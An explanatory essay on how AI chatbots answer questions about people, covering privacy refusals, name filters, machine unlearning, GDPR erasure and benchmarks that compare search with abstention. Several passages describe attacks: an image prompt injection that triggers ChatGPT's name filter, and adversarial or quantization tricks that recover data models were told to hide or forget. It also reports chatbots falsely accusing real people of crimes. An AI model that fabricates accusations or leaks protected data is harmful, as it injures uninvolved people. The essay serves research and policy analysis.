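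A system also links details to tell namesakes apart. If it isn't allowed to connect the planning officer with the runner, it can't tell whether they are the same Owen Tarrant. There are also good reasons to assemble a profile. The women who checked Daejon Love's claim to be a 49ers player needed this kind of help. A blanket ban on linking details would protect fraudsters along with everyone else. A more workable rule would let a system check what someone has publicly claimed about their work or identity, but not infer their health, home or family life.

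### Why the two refusals blur in practice

A reply such as "I don't have information about private individuals" could mean that the model doesn't recognise the name, that it is following a privacy rule, or both. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is even vaguer, and OpenAI lists it among the wrong replies to the Acme request.

Training data encourages this. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues sorted refusals into 16 categories, covering both things a model cannot do and things it should not do, and hand-labelled more than 8,600 examples from public training datasets. They criticise existing refusal taxonomies and test sets for often covering only things a model should not do. If most of the refusals a model trains on are responses to dangerous requests, such as how to build a weapon, it gets little practice in explaining that it lacks a fact, and may give the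 same apology when asked for a stranger's birthday.

Benchmarks count every reply without an answer as an abstention, so the published scores can't separate refusals about privacy from admissions of ignorance. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* explains that the company fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information, even when it exists online. Training of this kind could partly explain why o1 appears to have declined far more often on PersonQA than on SimpleQA, and Gemma far more often about people than about cities. Some of what looks like awareness of ignorance may therefore be caution about privacy.

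A reward of 0 for every refusal has the same weakness in training. A model that withholds a home address gets the same score as one that doesn't know a politician's birthplace. If the home address is in the answer key, the model even earns a reward for revealing it.

*MultiPriv* has the opposite difficulty because it measures what models can extract, so it counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures. GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.58 on its tests of recognising and extracting private details. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether GPT-4o was less able to identify the details or refused more often, although Sun and colleagues report refusal rates separately. They also found that protection varied with the language and the type of information.

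To tell a refusal about privacy from one about ignorance, researchers need to know what the model can answer. *Can Language Models Be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?* (2023) asked models questions about people and told them to protect certain categories of information, so researchers could compare the replies with what the models could answer without that instruction. Simple adversarial prompts often got around the instruction, which shows that the models had withheld information they could provide.

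In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) controlled what the assistants knew, though they studied stored user data and not public facts. They posed as invented users of five commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and gave the assistants personal details too unusual to guess by luck. Adversarial questions could elicit health details that direct questions had not, so a failure to answer directly did not mean that the assistant lacked the information. In a separate test, Gemini sent emails for the user and leaked 31.9% of the stored details to the recipients. OpenAI's restaurant example is meant to prevent this kind of disclosure.

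### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, stop when it reached the name and show an error message. A handful of other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having been jailed for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, a US law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation.

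OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. It soon lifted that block but left some of the others in place. By then, users were already speculating about which David Mayer had something to hide. Many settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family, who denied asking for his name to be removed. The unexplained refusal made users suspect a secret and drew far more attention to the name than an ordinary answer would have.

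Ars Technica reported that the blocked names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so the filter evidently worked on ChatGPT's output and left the models' knowledge unchanged. It also matched the name rather than the person, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT for a class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an attacker could use the filter to end a conversation by hiding the name in faint text in an image that ChatGPT read.

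For someone like Hood, a filter takes effect at once and stops ChatGPT from repeating the accusation next to his name, which training can't guarantee. But it also blocks every true statement about him and every statement about anyone else called Brian Hood.

### Training a model to forget

Machine unlearning tries to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues created a test for this with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned models on all the answers and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. One method trains the model to profess ignorance by minimising

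$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in D_R}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(a \mid q)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{q\in D_F}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(\text{"I don't know"} \mid q)\bigr] .$$

The first term preserves the model's answers about the authors it should remember (*D<sub>R</sub>*). The second replaces its answers about the others (*D<sub>F</sub>*) with variants of "I don't know".

The training examples look just like those used for abstention, but they pair "I don't know" with facts that the model knows. The reply becomes true only if the training removes that knowledge. If it changes only the reply, the developer has taught the model to make a false statement.

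*TOFU* checks this with a truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right one, after adjusting for length. Suppose a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.2 and the right one 0.6, for a ratio of 0.33. Training it to reply "I don't know" might cut these to 0.02 and 0.06, and the model would almost never state the fact. But the ratio would still be 0.33, because the right answer would still be three times as probable as the average wrong one. The researchers compared these ratios with those of a model that had never been trained on data about the authors. None of the four unlearning methods they tried was effective.

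Later tests support this. *RWKU* (2024) tried to remove knowledge of 200 famous real people. Afterwards, fill-in-the-blank questions and adversarial prompts drew out more of it than ordinary questions did. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, using news articles and books instead of facts about people. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten material on average, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a routine way to save memory. This is probably because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid it.

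These results fit the earlier finding that models can store a fact they fail to recall. Methods may have improved since, but Jarin and colleagues still described reliable removal as an open challenge in 2026. In their audit, all five assistants revealed some details about a user after their stored notes on that user were deleted, even though deleting notes should be easier than changing weights.

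### Accuracy, erasure and blocked answers

Under European law, it matters whether a fact has been removed or only hidden. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Individuals can demand correction. They can also demand erasure on certain grounds, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and information. People have these rights even if they aren't customers, and Anthropic's *Model training notice* acknowledges that training may incidentally involve personal data of people who have never registered with its services.

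In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person. The group later filed another complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer.

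One argument for accepting such a block is that a false date in the weights does no harm until a user reads it. The EU Court of Justice also set a precedent in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, under which a search engine may have to remove links from the results for someone's name even if the original page lawfully stays online. Hamburg's data protection authority went further in 2024, arguing that a language model's weights don't contain personal data, so the rights to correction and erasure apply to a system's inputs and outputs. The law also requires reasonable steps, which may not include retraining a huge model to correct one birth date.

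Critics reply that blocking an answer doesn't make the data accurate, and that a person shouldn't have to disappear from ChatGPT to get a date corrected. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and called for case-by-case assessment of how likely it is that someone could extract the data, including through ordinary questions. If someone can extract it, a filter only hides data that the model still holds. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the UK regulator accepts that correction or erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it.

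Blocking also doesn't settle whether the developer should have used the data in the first place, because it prevents only further disclosure. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada began investigating OpenAI in April 2023 over a complaint that it had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent.

Both sides are partly right, because they describe different errors. When a model invents a birthday that wasn't in its training data, the weights contain no record of that date to erase. Training the model to abstain more reliably, or blocking that particular claim, is a sensible remedy, provided it works however the user words the question. When a model has memorised a true home address, the critics have the stronger case, since the address is still in the weights for anyone who gets past the filter. With an open model, the developer can't enforce a filter,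 because people who download the weights can run them without it.

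## How do the two approaches compare on the same questions?

A fair comparison asks a model the same questions twice, once from memory and once with search. Most of these tests cover many subjects besides people. Some count only right answers, so their scores don't distinguish abstentions from fabrications.

### Deciding by fame

An early comparison, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022), introduced PopQA, a set of roughly 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Mallen and colleagues measured each subject's fame by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered the questions first from memory, then with one Wikipedia paragraph that a search program had picked.

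| | Right with the paragraph | Not right with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Not right from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it also changed one answer in ten from right to wrong. In those cases, the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 88% where retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one. The gains were largest for obscure subjects. For famous ones, GPT-3 could often answer correctly without retrieval, and an unhelpful paragraph could lead it to a wrong answer.

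Search helped more than model size on the obscure questions. GPT-3 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly from memory, only slightly more than the 16% for the much smaller GPT-NeoX 20B. With retrieval, a model even smaller than GPT-NeoX 20B beat GPT-3 on these questions.

The researchers' solution, adaptive retrieval, searches only when the subject's page views are below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version reached 46.5%, or 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Always choosing the better of GPT-3's two answers in the table would have given 51%, so a simple measure of fame captured much of the possible gain. (The comparison is rough, because the best version also had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph for the famous subjects.)

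These models are long out of date. A person's fame is also a risky basis for deciding whether to answer from memory, because doing so can lead to the mistakes described earlier with the judoka Yoko Ono and the pope.

### Search switched off and on

Newer models gain far more from search. OpenAI first published o3's PersonQA results without search, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for o3 with browsing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds a test in which models write biographies of notable people. In that test, o3 checks every claim using web access. The biography figures come from two charts in that card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

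| Test | Model | Wrong without search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, share of questions | o3 | 33% | 2.4% |
| SimpleQA, share of questions | o3 | 46% | 4.6% |
| Biographies, share of claims | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| Biographies, share of claims | GPT-5 thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

With search, o3's correct answers on PersonQA rose from 59% to 96.6%, and its abstentions fell from 8% to about 1%. Search reduced fabrication by supplying answers, but it did little to make o3 abstain when it had none. Of the questions o3 didn't get right, it still gave a wrong answer to about 70%, compared with 80% without search.

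OpenAI may have updated o3 between tests. Its SimpleQA error rate without search was 51% in the original system card and 46% in the GPT-5 card, but a shift of that size can't explain a fall to 4.6%. A bigger limitation is that PersonQA uses publicly available facts, so a search could in principle find nearly every answer. We can infer little from the 96.6% about questions on people whose details nobody has published.

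At such low error rates, mistakes in the answer key also begin to noticeably affect scores. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent, a related system, sometimes lost points on SimpleQA because its research had found possible flaws in the grading, such as errors on Wikipedia.

In the biographies, GPT-5 thinking had a lower error rate from memory (3.7%) than o3 had with search (5.7%). So for notable people, a better model can reduce errors more than adding search does. The error rate alone doesn't show whether GPT-5 thinking knew more or left more out. In ordinary ChatGPT use with search on, leaving things out seems to have helped it little. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7, but 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's responses contained a major false claim, compared with 22.0% of o3's.

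SimpleQA allows a rough comparison between abstention and search. Both greatly reduced wrong answers, but only search increased right ones. Without search, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while its successor, GPT-5 thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only two fewer right ones. Search replaced 41 of o3's wrong answers per hundred questions with right ones.

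### When finding a source is not enough

Easy questions can make search look better than it is. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 difficult opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming for *HalluHard*, and had a second model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the source, read the full text where it could, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the citation was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. For programming, the judge counted a response as a hallucination if it used software packages or functions that don't exist.

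| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but each model did slightly worse with search in one subject. The rates count a true claim with a misremembered citation as a hallucination, which makes the results without search look worse and probably exaggerates the benefit of search.

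Search improved the citations themselves the most. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but claims that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One likely reason is that the models couldn't open many papers in PDF format to check the details. A system that finds the councillor's profile but not the article about her teaching career could likewise cite a real page for a detail it never read.

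Mistakes also carried over within a conversation. Depending on the model, 4–20% of the incorrect references in a first reply to a research question reappeared later. So if a chatbot invents an employer for someone in its first reply, its answer to a follow-up question about that job may rely on the invention.

None of the four subjects is people, but a second experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closer. They asked models 350 short questions without letting them search. Some questions were about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and others were about invented ones. For instance, the researchers asked for the dimensions of a painting by Abir Karmakar and who wrote a paper that doesn't exist. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the real ones. The researchers suggest that the few traces real items leave in the training data prompt the models to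 guess but don't give them enough information to answer correctly.

This matches Claude Haiku's behaviour with Michael Batkin, whose name it didn't recognise, and Andrej Karpathy, whose name it did. It also shows a weakness in the obvious way to combine the two approaches, searching only when the model says it doesn't know. Such a system would skip the search for minor public figures, even though there is often information about them to find. It would still search for strangers, but there may be nothing to find. It is safer to search by default for anyone who isn't very well known.

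Search can't settle a question that doesn't identify its subject. Xie and colleagues included questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Nine models declined to give a definite answer to such questions only 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. "Where was Ruth Calloway born?" has the same problem if the user doesn't say which Ruth Calloway they mean.

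### A false murder conviction

The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, shows what adding search can do for one person. In August 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

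In the complaint it filed for him in Norway, noyb (2025) explains that nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. These details could make the rest more convincing to anyone who knew him.

OpenAI later had ChatGPT search the web when users ask who somebody is. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT then stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The formal complaint says only that the new version may be less likely to repeat the story. noyb doesn't quote the new answers, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT found accurate pages about him or replied that it had found nothing. Answering "I don't know who that is" would also have avoided the accusation, without any search.

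noyb argues that search left the main problem unresolved. The false information may still be in the model, and the group argues that Holmen can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. OpenAI also uses conversations for training by default, so an invented story could in principle become training data. noyb alleges that OpenAI doesn't honour people's legal right to see the data it holds on them, so Holmen can't check. The group wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. noyb's case page still lists the complaint as pending, with the Irish data protection authority now in charge.

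Whether or not the model holds a record to delete, noyb's concern matters in practice because search protects Holmen only when the model uses it. As OpenAI notes, many requests from developers' own software don't use browsing, so an app built on the same model might still answer questions about him from memory.

Search could also now introduce errors about Holmen, because the complaint made news and many of the pages that mention him probably put his name next to a description of the murders. A system that misreads those pages could repeat the false story as fact. Copilot made a similar mistake when it blamed Martin Bernklau for crimes he had reported on.

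### What a wrong answer costs

Which approach is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose three systems get the same 100 questions about people. The first can't search but abstains when unsure. The second always searches and always answers. The third searches and abstains if it finds too little. The numbers here are invented. Each system's score is the number of right answers minus *k* times the number of wrong ones, as under an open rubric with penalty *k*.

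| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 3 | Score at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention only | 36 | 5 | 59 | 31 | 21 | −14 |
| Retrieval that always answers | 68 | 32 | 0 | 36 | −28 | −252 |
| Both combined | 67 | 7 | 26 | 60 | 46 | −3 |

At *k* = 1, retrieval scores slightly higher than abstention because it gives 32 more right answers and only 27 more wrong ones. Abstention scores higher once *k* exceeds 32/27, or about 1.2. The combined system scores highest at both *k* = 1 and *k* = 3.

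For a birthplace, *k* might be about 1 if the reader is only curious, because being told Leeds instead of York does little harm, about as much as the right answer does good. The value would be higher for someone using the birthplace to check a stranger's identity.

For a criminal accusation, *k* could easily be 50, because the harm falls on someone who never asked the question and may not know about the answer, and a later correction may not reach everybody who read it. At *k* = 50, all three systems score far below zero, so declining every question would be better than using any of them as they stand. At this value of *k*, a system should state an accusation only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. This scoring ignores the harm that withholding a true accusation can do.

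The penalty has to apply to each claim, because an innocent question can produce an accusation, as it did when Holmen asked who he was. Suppose one of the combined system's seven wrong answers is a false accusation with *k* = 50, and every other error has *k* = 1. Its score falls from 60 to 11. The abstaining system still scores 31 if none of its errors is an accusation.

The combined row is also optimistic. It is equivalent to withholding 26 of the second system's answers, 25 wrong and only one right. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues trained were less selective, losing about one right answer for every seven wrong ones they avoided. At that rate, avoiding 25 wrong answers would mean losing about four right ones, and the combined system would still lead, with 57 points at *k* = 1 and 43 at *k* = 3.

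The combined system would lose its lead if it were bad at telling when its evidence supports an answer. If it withheld 32% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, matching Llama 3 8B's refusal rates after Trust-Align training, it would be left with about 46 right and 11 wrong. It would then score 35 at *k* = 1, just behind retrieval alone, and 13 at *k* = 3, well behind abstention alone.

### Where each approach is likely to fail

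The totals also depend on whom the questions are about. If more of them were about people with little or no written record, the system that always answers would give more wrong answers, while the system that can abstain might mostly decline more often. The table lists the most likely failure for each type of question.

| Type of question | Abstention only | Retrieval that always answers | Both combined |
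|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person | Gives an outdated fact from memory | Replaces a correct memory with something from an unhelpful page | Declines a question it could have answered from memory |
| Obscure but documented person | Declines although a page has the answer, or guesses if the name is familiar | Adds unsupported details to supported ones | Declines because the search missed the right page |
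| Undocumented person or fact | Guesses if the name seems familiar | Fills the gap with a guess and cites a related page | Mistakes a related page for sufficient evidence |
| Shared name | Describes the more famous person | Describes the more famous person or merges the two | Makes the same mistake, because each claim has a source |
| Falsely documented person | Declines without exposing the false claim, or repeats it if it was in the training data | Repeats the false claim with a citation | Repeats the false claim, because the page appears to answer the question |
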